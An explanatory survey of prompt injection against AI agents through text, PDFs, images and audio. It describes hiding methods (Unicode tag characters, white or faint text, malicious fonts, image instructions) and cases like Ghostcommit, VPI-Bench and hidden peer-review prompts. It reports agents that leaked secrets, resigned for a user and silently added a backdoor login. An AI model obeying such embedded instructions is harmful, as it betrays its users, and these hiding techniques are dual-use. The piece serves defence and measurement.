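# Prompt injection through text, images, audio and video in AI agents

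## How agents turn files, sounds and screens into input

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one small predicted piece at a time. The attacker places an instruction among the other material the model receives, and the model carries it out. The harm depends on what the software can do, and agents can do a lot. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (the command line of a computer). For example, the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, views web pages, clicks and types as the user would, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in.

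In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the agent processes for its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 chatbot, whose sidebar could read the page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker discovered. An email in the user's inbox contains an instruction to send a letter of resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instruction and resigns on the user's behalf.

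A jailbreak can use similar tricks, but the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce what its makers forbid. In indirect injection, the user is the victim. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction early on. It matters for defence because training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaks but does much less against an injected instruction to forward an email. Forwarding emails is part of the agent's job, and the only thing wrong with the request is who made it. Usage varies somewhat, and *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the end user is the attacker.

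### One sequence for instructions and data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the entry to the database separately from the command, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it predicts the next token with no mechanism for separating instructions from data.

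Developers therefore wrap each stretch of the sequence in tags that name its role, such as "user" or "tool output", and train the model to give some roles precedence over others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine how the model internally represents a text's role. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a token. Because the words were the same, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations. The researchers then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For the passages in which the model reasons to itself, the probe assigned the "reasoning" role a probability of 85% with correct tags,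 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The style of the text had the same effect on the activations as the tag, and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. This is a correlation, and outsiders cannot use the probe on closed commercial models because it needs access to a model's internals. Models also do not obey everything they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, the OpenAI models they tested obeyed it at most 2% of the time, except gpt-oss-20b, which did so 26% of the time. The rates rose to between 56% and 70% when the injected text was in a style that the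 models treated as a trusted source. The low rates may therefore show that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to keep track of where text came from.

Research on systems design reaches a similar conclusion. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current methods of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics. It adds that even perfect separation would not prevent all harm, because false data can do harm without containing any instruction. For example, an agent that follows only its user's instructions could still copy a fraudulent account number from an invoice into a payment form.

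### Four steps from the source to the model

An extraction pipeline is the series of steps that turn a file, screen, recording or video into input for the model. Suppose a customer leaves an insurance office a recorded message about a car accident, and an agent has to open the claim.

The agent first uses a tool to fetch its input. When the tool collects a recording from a mailbox, it may deliver only the sound file, or also the subject line, file name and description fields, all of which an outsider can write. For a web page, it can deliver a screenshot, the HTML code, or the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. Chhabra and colleagues report attacks on web agents through the accessibility tree and through HTML elements that the page never displays. Fetching can also lose content, such as an attachment above the size limit, or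 misidentify its source. If a colleague forwards a stranger's recording, for example, the agent's records may show only the colleague.

Next the pipeline transforms the file, since models accept only certain formats and sizes. It resamples sound and cuts it into pieces. The sample code in OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), written for an insurance line, takes 24,000 samples a second, applies noise reduction, and ends the speaker's turn after 800 milliseconds of silence. That sampling rate removes all frequencies above 12,000 hertz. If a caller pauses to look for a policy number, the code may split one sentence into two turns. Shrinking a picture removes detail and blends neighbouring pixels, which can produce shapes that nobody could make out in the original. Video loses even more. A tool that keeps one frame a second from a film shot at 30 frames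 a second discards 29 of every 30 frames. If the frame it keeps contains an image that was on screen for only a thirtieth of a second, that image may represent the whole second.

Recognition turns audio samples and pixels into words or features. Speech recognition handles recordings, and OCR (optical character recognition) handles text in images. In an example from OpenAI, a caller's "auto accident" appears in the transcript as "otoo accident", which is visibly wrong. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives a more serious case, a quiz question about a "mountie" at a subway. The recogniser transcribed the word as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and the system answered New York instead of Toronto. Recognition can also add material, for instance when speech from a background television is transcribed and attributed to the caller. Quality may also drop from one day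 to the next if the pipeline has a fallback chain, an ordered list of tools in which the next takes over when one fails.

In the last step, placing, software inserts the result into the model's context, the sequence from which the model predicts, under a label the developer chose. Software may cut off the end of long material at this step. The speaker in a voice assistant is usually the user, so a developer may well label all transcribed speech as user input, which gives a stranger's recording the same standing as the user's own words. Even with the right label, a bare transcript usually lacks information about its origin (who produced it and how it reached the agent), its fidelity (how accurately it matches the recording) and its authority (whether it may instruct the agent at all).

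Together, these steps can create a perception gap, a difference between what a person sees or hears and what the model receives. David C gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV with an instruction to approve it for interview. The recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV, but the model that scores it also receives the hidden text. Checking the original by eye therefore doesn't reveal the instruction.

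### Cascaded and end-to-end systems

How a system recognises images and sounds determines whether anyone can inspect what the model receives. A cascaded system first converts an image or sound to text, then gives the text to a language model. In an end-to-end system, the model takes in image or audio features directly, so there is no intermediate text to inspect. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the end-to-end design as three operations. An encoder *E* turns each input *X* into a list of numbers, *Z*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ). A fusion function combines the lists, *Z* = *f*(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ). A decoder then produces the output, *Y* = *g*(*Z*). In speech models, a projection layer connects the speech encoder to the language model, which then works on acoustic features that a cascade would have discarded (*You Are the Trigger*, 2026).

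The speech cascade is attractive for security because it produces a text transcript as an intermediate step. A filter can search the transcript for planted instructions before the agent acts, and an investigator can review it afterwards. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this design, which it calls "chained", for work that involves many approvals, and mentions policy checks on the transcript before the agent responds.

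An end-to-end system may not produce a transcript to scan, and any transcript it does provide can be misleading. In OpenAI's Realtime API, which gives developers access to its voice models, a separate speech recognition model writes the transcript. OpenAI tells developers to treat it as a "rough guide", and it may arrive after the voice model has begun to respond. A filter on that text therefore checks a different model's interpretation of the audio, possibly too late. Developers can instead ask the voice model itself for a transcript in a second request, which in OpenAI's examples cost 3 to 5 times as much for the latest turn alone and 16 to 22 times as much with the whole conversation. This reduces mismatches, but a model that has just followed an injected instruction in the recording may not transcribe it reliably.

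Billa compared end-to-end speech models with cascades that used the same language model, with Whisper large-v3 for speech recognition. Ultravox v0.6 behaved almost like its cascade. On a news classification task, their agreement reached 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio-7B agreed with its cascade less, between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks where the words alone suffice. Billa also found the words of the transcript emerging in the models' internal states, so some end-to-end systems seem to build a transcript where an ordinary text filter cannot reach it. Direct access to sound did not make end-to-end models more accurate in noise. With background babble as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points on a sentiment task, while the strongest cascade lost 2.6. None of these recordings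 was an attack, so the similarities may not hold under attack.

### The first demonstrations with images and sounds

Greshake and colleagues had already constructed an example with instructions in an image. In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out to show that both images and sounds could carry an injection. They targeted two small open end-to-end models, LLaVA-7B for images and PandaGPT-7B for images and sound. They first tried adding written text to the image or a spoken command to the recording. This did not work on either model, but they noted that it might work on models trained to read text in images or understand voice commands.

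The researchers succeeded when they altered the pixels or the sound wave directly. They used the model's internals to compute changes that would make it produce text of their choosing. In one demonstration, a user asks PandaGPT about a sound clip and gets a phishing message. In others, the model's first answer contains the attacker's instruction and becomes part of the conversation history. The model then follows the instruction from that point on, for example by talking like a pirate, but can still answer questions about the picture. The chatbot doesn't need internet access, because the user supplies the file.

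These attacks were proofs of concept. The researchers had full access to the models, set no limit on how much they altered the input, and reported no success rates. In the pirate type of attack, the user could read the instruction in the first answer. Later research has dealt mostly with images. Of 65 peer-reviewed works on attacks and vulnerabilities that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, and 4 deal with video specifically.

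### Attack success rate

Most later studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted, as the study defines it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that two such rates may measure very different things. In one example, a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat gave success rates of 89% and 31%. The experimenters had drawn 392 responses to each request for the first method and kept the most promising, but had drawn only one for the second. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 98%.

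The average success rate for single tries also doesn't determine the success rate over repeated tries. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the rate is 1% after one try and still 1% after 392. This applies to injection as well as jailbreaks. For injection, the sensible number of tries to consider depends on the attacker's situation. Someone with one chance to place a comment on a page is worse off than someone who can send a hundred emails.

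Tests differ just as much in what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker can inspect the model's internals. In a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box tests fall in between. Of the 65 works in the table by Jain and colleagues, 36 are black-box, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. The automated attacker that OpenAI built for Atlas received the target agent's reasoning traces, which the company keeps from outsiders, so its successes are better evidence of where the agent is weak than of how often an outsider would succeed.

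A person or program then has to decide which attacks count as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates average 46% and 60%. The criterion for success may also differ between studies. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wanted a chatbot to produce a certain text, whereas Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a secret file to a remote server. If an agent said it would send the file but then couldn't find it, the attack would succeed by the first criterion but not the second.

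## Instructions hidden in text and document files

Software also extracts the text from documents and web pages before a model receives it. A file stores each character as a numeric code, and a viewer looks up that code in a font to find the shape to draw, called a glyph. Extraction software usually copies the codes without drawing the glyphs. This creates a perception gap, because people see glyphs while the model receives codes. An attacker can exploit the gap by using characters that have no glyph, styling ordinary characters so that people can't read them, or supplying a font that draws the wrong glyphs.

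### Characters with no visible form

Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, contains a block of "tag" characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) that correspond to the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. Almost no font displays them, as *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains, so a sentence written in tag characters is invisible on screen. Several models still read these characters as text and follow instructions written in them. *Trust No AI* (2024) credits this discovery to Riley Goodside and adds that models can also write tag characters. An attacker who influences a model could therefore make it hide data in a link for the user to click.

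*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) also tests a binary encoding, in which two kinds of zero-width character stand for 0 and 1. Each letter takes eight of these invisible characters, and the model has to work out the code, whereas each tag character corresponds to one letter.

A program can find all of these characters by their codes, which makes them easier to remove than other hidden text. A filter still needs exceptions, because Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, and the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters.

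### Stored text and rendered page

A PDF page consists largely of drawing commands, such as those that place characters at a certain position in a certain font and colour. A viewer carries out these commands to produce the rendered page, while a text parser extracts the characters and usually discards their colour and position. One file therefore yields two versions of its content, the text layer and the rendered page, and the format does not require them to match. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that an attack called PDF Mirage used this gap against online services before today's language models existed.

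*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide text from view while keeping it in the file. The text can match the background, be tiny or fully transparent, lie behind a picture or beyond the edge of the page, or use a PDF mode that draws neither the outline nor the inside of the letters. Most of these methods have equivalents on web pages. Extraction tools also differ in which hidden text they extract. In Murray's trials in August 2025, ChatGPT received text from a switched-off layer and from outside the page's outer boundary, while the common tool pdftotext ignored both. A security team that inspects files with one parser may therefore miss text that reaches the model through another.

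People already use invisible styling to hide instructions in documents outside research labs. According to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion in July 2026 that contained instructions to AI models in three-point white type, and he was later sanctioned. The article also cites a study that found hidden prompts in about 1% of 196,682 résumés.

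Fonts can also hide instructions. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious font as one that maps one or more character codes to the wrong glyphs. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) used such fonts in its test papers. The file stored an instruction, while the page showed something harmless, such as a copyright notice. Selecting the page with a mouse often exposes white text, because a seemingly blank area lights up. With a malicious font, the reader would only see an ordinary notice highlighted, and would have to paste it into another program to discover the instruction.

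### One page, three readings

Suppose a supplier sends a one-page quotation as a PDF, and a buyer's agent has to summarise it. The page's content depends on who or what reads it.

| On the page | Text-layer parser | OCR of the rendered page | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in black type | Price | Price | Price |
| Expiry date on a stamp, stored as a picture | Nothing | Expiry date | Expiry date |
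| Instruction in white type | Instruction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Instruction in almost-white type | Instruction | Instruction | Nothing |
| Footer in a malicious font | Instruction | Copyright notice | Copyright notice |
| The name "Łukasz" | Łukasz | Lukasz | Łukasz |

The buyer sees a harmless quotation. The parser extracts three instructions but misses the expiry date, so an agent that relies on the parser's output could accept an expired offer even if it ignored the instructions. OCR extracts the date, one instruction and a misspelt name. The almost-white line is a real difficulty for OCR. Murray found that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read text that people could not distinguish from the page. Murray had to blur low-contrast areas to bring the program's results closer to what people see.

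### Hidden prompts in research preprints

Scientists who review papers for journals and conferences sometimes give the manuscript to a chatbot, often against the rules. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), contained hidden prompts meant for these chatbots. The prompts were in white or tiny type. The papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries.

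For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched arXiv for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three outlined the whole review, including strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was identical, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin treats the count as a lower limit because a search for known phrases misses new ones and authors can delete the text once the review is over.

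The same searches found no hidden prompts on four other preprint servers, including SSRN, or in published journal papers. Since then, the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* has retracted a paper containing one, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, has also found one in an SSRN preprint, in tiny type that matched the colour of a graph. The journal version of that preprint no longer contained the prompt, as Lin had suspected might happen.

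One of the authors whom Nikkei contacted withdrew his paper. Another, according to Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, defended the prompts as a measure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin rejects this defence, arguing that a real trap would contain a neutral or absurd instruction that exposes the reviewer without helping the author. The objection seems partly right, since people also write glowing reviews and such a review is therefore poor evidence of AI use. But the idea of a trap isn't absurd, and conference organisers soon set their own.

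Within days of the Nikkei report, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in *Publication Ethics* that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were not supposed to use language models. The organisers compared it to offering a bribe to someone who may not accept bribes. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. ICML's harsher 2026 rules, in *Peer-review Ethics*, allow organisers to reject all of an author's submissions over one injected prompt, whether or not every co-author knew about it.

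ICML's 2025 statement also allowed hidden prompts for detecting AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put one into every submission in 2026. For each paper, software drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and hidden instructions in the PDF directed any language model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so both phrases are very unlikely to appear in a review by accident. The organisers flagged 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews) by people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers by these reviewers.

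NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, set a similar trap that year, and it misfired at least once. According to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer saw the hidden text when he converted a PDF to Word. He could not tell from the PDF alone who had added the text, and he rejected the paper because he assumed that its authors were cheating. He withdrew his objection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper.

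### Whether hidden text changes reviews

Models often follow hidden instructions in papers. Shortly before the ICML deadline, Agarwal and colleagues tested models they do not name, and most of them included the requested phrases more than 80% of the time. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* reports 5,600 controlled tests on manuscripts published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86% (the abstract gives no model versions). Instructions near the beginning of a paper worked better than later ones.

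A model can follow a hidden instruction to include two phrases in a review, however, without judging the paper any differently. To show a changed verdict, a test has to compare reviews of the same paper with and without the hidden text, and the review without it must leave room for a more positive verdict. *Publish to Perish* (Collu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with a prompt that real authors had used. The model mentioned weaknesses despite the instruction not to, and its review was positive with or without the prompt. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) ran into the same problem on a larger scale, with 1,000 papers submitted to another conference. Simple injections raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted over 95% of papers without them.

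*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises controlled studies that provide better evidence of an effect. In these studies, hidden instructions raised ratings and reduced the weaknesses reported across several review systems. However, the hidden prompts made no difference when Lin explicitly asked Gemini for a negative review or critical comments. Authors who hide such text are therefore relying on the reviewer to ask for a general assessment and paste in the answer.

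### Comparing the two versions

Hidden text is in a document's stored text but not visible on the rendered page, so a program can extract both versions and compare them. Lin recommends this check for journ' submission portals. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, first searches the stored text for passages that resemble a short list of known injection phrases. For each suspicious passage, it renders the smallest part of the page that should contain it, runs OCR on that image, and lists the stored words that OCR did not find. It raises an alarm only if the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage, so an article that openly quotes an injection prompt, as many security papers do, passes.

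The tool found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray constructed, which covered every kind of invisible styling described above as well as a malicious font. It also found at least part of the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents he had collected, mostly CVs and preprints. But he had found many of them by searching for phrases like those on the tool's list, so this result is weak evidence of how well the tool detects prompts in unfamiliar wording.

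Murray then ran the tool on the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025 and got three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.09%. Two came from non-English characters and one from deliberately small print. But the organisers had said a handful of accepted papers contained hidden prompts, and the tool found none. Either their authors had removed the prompts from the public versions or the tool missed them, so the run measures how often the tool raises false alarms but not how well it detects hidden prompts. Each paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop, which is acceptable for a journal but slow for an agent that opens dozens of files while its user waits.

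The low false alarm rate depends on the search for suspicious phrases, because a comparison alone would flag many harmless files. When an office scans a contract, the software commonly stores its OCR result as invisible text behind the picture so that people can search the document. Comparing words would flag every difference between the old OCR and the new one, and a rule against invisible text would flag every page. A comparison would also flag other text that isn't displayed, such as picture descriptions for blind readers (if the extractor includes them), collapsed menus on web pages, and the traps that ICML and NeurIPS themselves set. Conference papers are rarely scans, so Murray's rate may not hold for an archive of old contracts.

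A detector can also examine a PDF's drawing commands before the parser discards them. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs to test this. PromptGuard, a Meta classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the injected files. A detector that combined the text with features of the PDF's structure missed 2 of 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms. Based on the reported figures, all 78 were among the 973 harmless files built to resemble the injected ones, a rate of 8%. Some files spelled out instructions with the first letters of lines. When the detector had not been trained on that method, it did worse than chance at ranking those files above harmless ones. The test used only generated PDFs and included no scans.

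Comparing a document's stored text with the visible page cannot detect manipulation in plain sight. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of papers, and the ratings rose by up to 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and up to 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Murray's tool can also miss instructions inside a picture, because it checks only whether the stored words appear on the page, and the words in a picture are not in the stored text.

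## Instructions carried by images

Text extraction skips the words in a picture, but many agents also give the picture to a model that can read them. A coding agent may open a diagram in a project's documentation, and a browser agent may take a screenshot after every click. Whoever drew the diagram or supplied part of the page can then add text to the model's input.

Reports of instructions "hidden in an image" can refer to different kinds of attack. In a typographic injection, the model reads words written in the picture, much as a person would. In an image-scaling attack, the words become legible only after software shrinks the picture. In an adversarial perturbation, the attacker alters pixel values, without adding words, so that the model responds as if it had received a different picture.

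These attacks differ in what the attacker needs to know and in which checks can catch them. In the table, "OCR scanner" means a filter that extracts text from an image using OCR and searches it for instructions before the model receives the image.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Could a person notice? | Could an OCR scanner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic injection | Where the agent is likely to look | Yes, unless the text is very faint | Often, but it may miss slanted text |
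| Image scaling | How the software shrinks images, and to what size | Not at full size | Only if it reads the shrunken copy |
| Adversarial perturbation | The inner workings of the model or of a similar one | Rarely, if the changes are small | No, because there is no text |

### Instructions in a project's pictures

Typographic injection only works on models that can read text in images. It failed on the small models that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested in 2023, but models have since learned to read screenshots and diagrams, and the attack now works on commercial products.

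The ASSET Research Group, an academic security team, demonstrated this in July 2026 with Ghostcommit, an attack on AI coding agents. It begins with a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that human and AI reviewers check before the project accepts it. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that the researchers' first version contained an open, plain-text instruction to send out the project's .env file, where developers keep passwords and access keys. Two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, caught it immediately and rated it severe.

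The researchers then split the attack between two files. They put the instructions in an image and pointed to it from AGENTS.md, as Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains. Projects use AGENTS.md to tell coding agents about their conventions, so an agent has good reason to follow it. Here, the researchers used it to tell the agent to get a value from the image for the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. A reviewer that reads only text sees what looks like an unusual but harmless convention. The attack takes effect later, when a developer gives the agent some other task and the agent consults the image.

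NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that human reviewers, AI text reviewers and secret scanners all missed the Ghostcommit attack. Secret scanners search code for strings that look like passwords or keys, but Ghostcommit had the agent encode the stolen secrets as whole numbers, which don't match those patterns. People who check a code change rarely study its illustrations, which explains why the human reviewers missed it. Sood concludes in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that developers still need to supervise AI coding tools. In this case, a person or program would have had to open the image, because checking only the text of the change would not have helped.

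The outcome depended heavily on the coding tool. According to NSFOCUS, the code editor Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked secrets with several different models, while Anthropic's Claude Code refused even when it ran the same model. A coding tool supplies the model's standing instructions and controls which files the model receives and which actions need approval. Any of these could explain the difference. NSFOCUS concludes that the tool's security boundaries matter more than the model's training, but the comparison doesn't quite establish this. Claude Code explicitly refused, so its standing instructions may have helped the model recognise the attack, which would still depend partly on the model's training. The comparison does show that testing a model in one tool cannot establish how safe it is in another.

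### Agents that work from screenshots

A coding agent opens an image occasionally, but a computer-use agent may depend on images for almost everything. It takes a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and takes another to see the result. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested what such agents do when the screen shows an attacker's request.

The benchmark has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. In each case, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as buying the cheapest glasses. The page shows a different request, such as to find a file with bank details and copy them into a form. This request appears as a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites and as a message on the other two. About 55% of the cases combine a leak of private data with an unauthorised action such as deleting a file. The attacker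 knows nothing about the agent or the user's task. Anyone watching the screen would easily notice the request, but the tests assume that the user has left the agent to work alone.

The researchers recorded how often each agent attempted the attacker's task and how often it completed it. Three language models classified the logs by majority vote, and the results matched human labels for 98% of attempts and 95% of completions. Each table cell gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate, in percent.

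| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Computer use, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Browser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
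| Browser, GPT-5 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 100.0 / 87.7 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 / 96.5 | 100.0 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 84.2 | 86.7 / 73.3 | 56.7 / 46.7 |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0 / 73.7 | 98.3 / 86.0 | 100.0 / 87.7 | 63.3 / 53.3 | 50.0 / 30.0 |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 / 79.0 | 100.0 / 75.4 | 100.0 / 82.5 | 80.0 / 70.0 | 56.7 / 41.7 |

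The computer-use agents worked from screenshots in Anthropic's framework and could also use files and the command line. The browser agents ran in an open-source framework and could act only on web pages. The browser agents' rates are higher, but they don't measure injection through images alone, because those agents could read the attacker's text in the page's HTML. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, yet it attempted every attack on the three sites with pop-ups, so it must have received the requests through the HTML. The two computer-use rows are therefore the better evidence about images, and those agents still completed up to about half of the attacks on a platform.

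Cao and colleagues attribute the gap between computer-use agents and browser agents partly to Anthropic's defences, which include training against injected instructions and an extra protective layer in its framework. The data support this only weakly. The computer-use agents faced the 71.6% of cases that need access to the user's machine, and the browser agents faced the other 28.4%, so the two groups had no cases in common. On Messenger, the gap is also reversed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed 46.2% of the attacks in Anthropic's framework and 16.7% in the one without those defences.

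The attacks worked better when the attacker's request resembled the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the email attacks when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. A request to send something stands out less when the agent is already writing replies. The 56.7% in the table is the average of the two rates, so it doesn't reflect the risk to either kind of user. The same effect may explain the low rates for computer-use agents on the BBC site, where the user wanted only a news summary and a pop-up with a request looked out of place.

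Messages are also the easiest route for an outsider, who can email anyone but would struggle to place a pop-up on Amazon. The computer-use agents recognised attacks in emails in under 16% of cases, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 64.4% of the attacks on Booking. Moving the malicious email from the top of the inbox to the bottom made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less vulnerable but Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable.

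The newer of the two Claude models attempted more attacks on four of the five platforms. A more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to follow injected instructions, but it can do more damage when it does. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens. It accepted the requests but wasn't skilled enough to carry them out, so a weak model's low completion rate can reflect a lack of skill rather than resistance to the attack.

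### Text that people and scanners read differently

An attacker can hide instructions from a person looking at the screen by making the text faint. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. The attack page showed light blue text on a yellow background, too faint for a person to notice. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant extracted the text and used the browser's tools to follow the instructions in it. Since these tools act with the user's logins, an instruction on one website could make the assistant act in the user's email or bank account.

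A screenshot combines everything on a page, including the site owner's content and strangers' comments, into a single picture. Filters that clean up the page's text don't examine that picture. According to Chaikin and Sahib, the Comet browser passed text extracted from the screenshot to the model without separating it from the user's question, so a stranger's words had the same standing as the user's.

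The researchers, who work for Brave, the maker of a competing browser, could not tell whether Comet used OCR because its code is not public. Without OCR, Perplexity would have no extracted text to filter for malicious instructions. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but the researchers did not measure how often it works. They reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October.

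Faint text should be easier for an OCR scanner to catch than for a person, as Murray found with PDFs. Slanted text may be harder for a scanner to catch. DeepKeep (2026), which sells AI security products, says that skewing words or distorting their perspective defeated OCR-based scanners, while the models could still read them. This is plausible because traditional OCR works best on straight lines of type, whereas vision models learn from photographs in which signs and labels appear at many angles.

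DeepKeep described an attack it calls InkJect in a press release. The attacker puts an image containing instructions in a public code repository, and a developer then asks a model to build something based on that repository. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website. The model also added a member login with an administrator account that the attacker could use, and didn't mention it. The company lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable and says success rates varied between them.

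The press release is a weak source for how serious the problem is, since its publisher sells protection against it. It says that models can read white text on a white background, but if the letters and the background are exactly the same colour, the image contains no trace of the letters. The text must have been slightly off-white or have reached the model by another route. The release also claims that academic researchers have almost ignored this kind of attack, although VPI-Bench had appeared a year earlier. Its main claim, that models follow instructions in an image that they would reject as text, does fit Ghostcommit, where reviewers caught the plain-text version and missed the one in the picture.

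If the claim about slanted text is right, an OCR scanner may miss text that the model can read, and it may flag text that is too faint for the model to read. Matching what the protected model can read is therefore more important than reading well in general. A developer who changes the model has to test the scanner again.

### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

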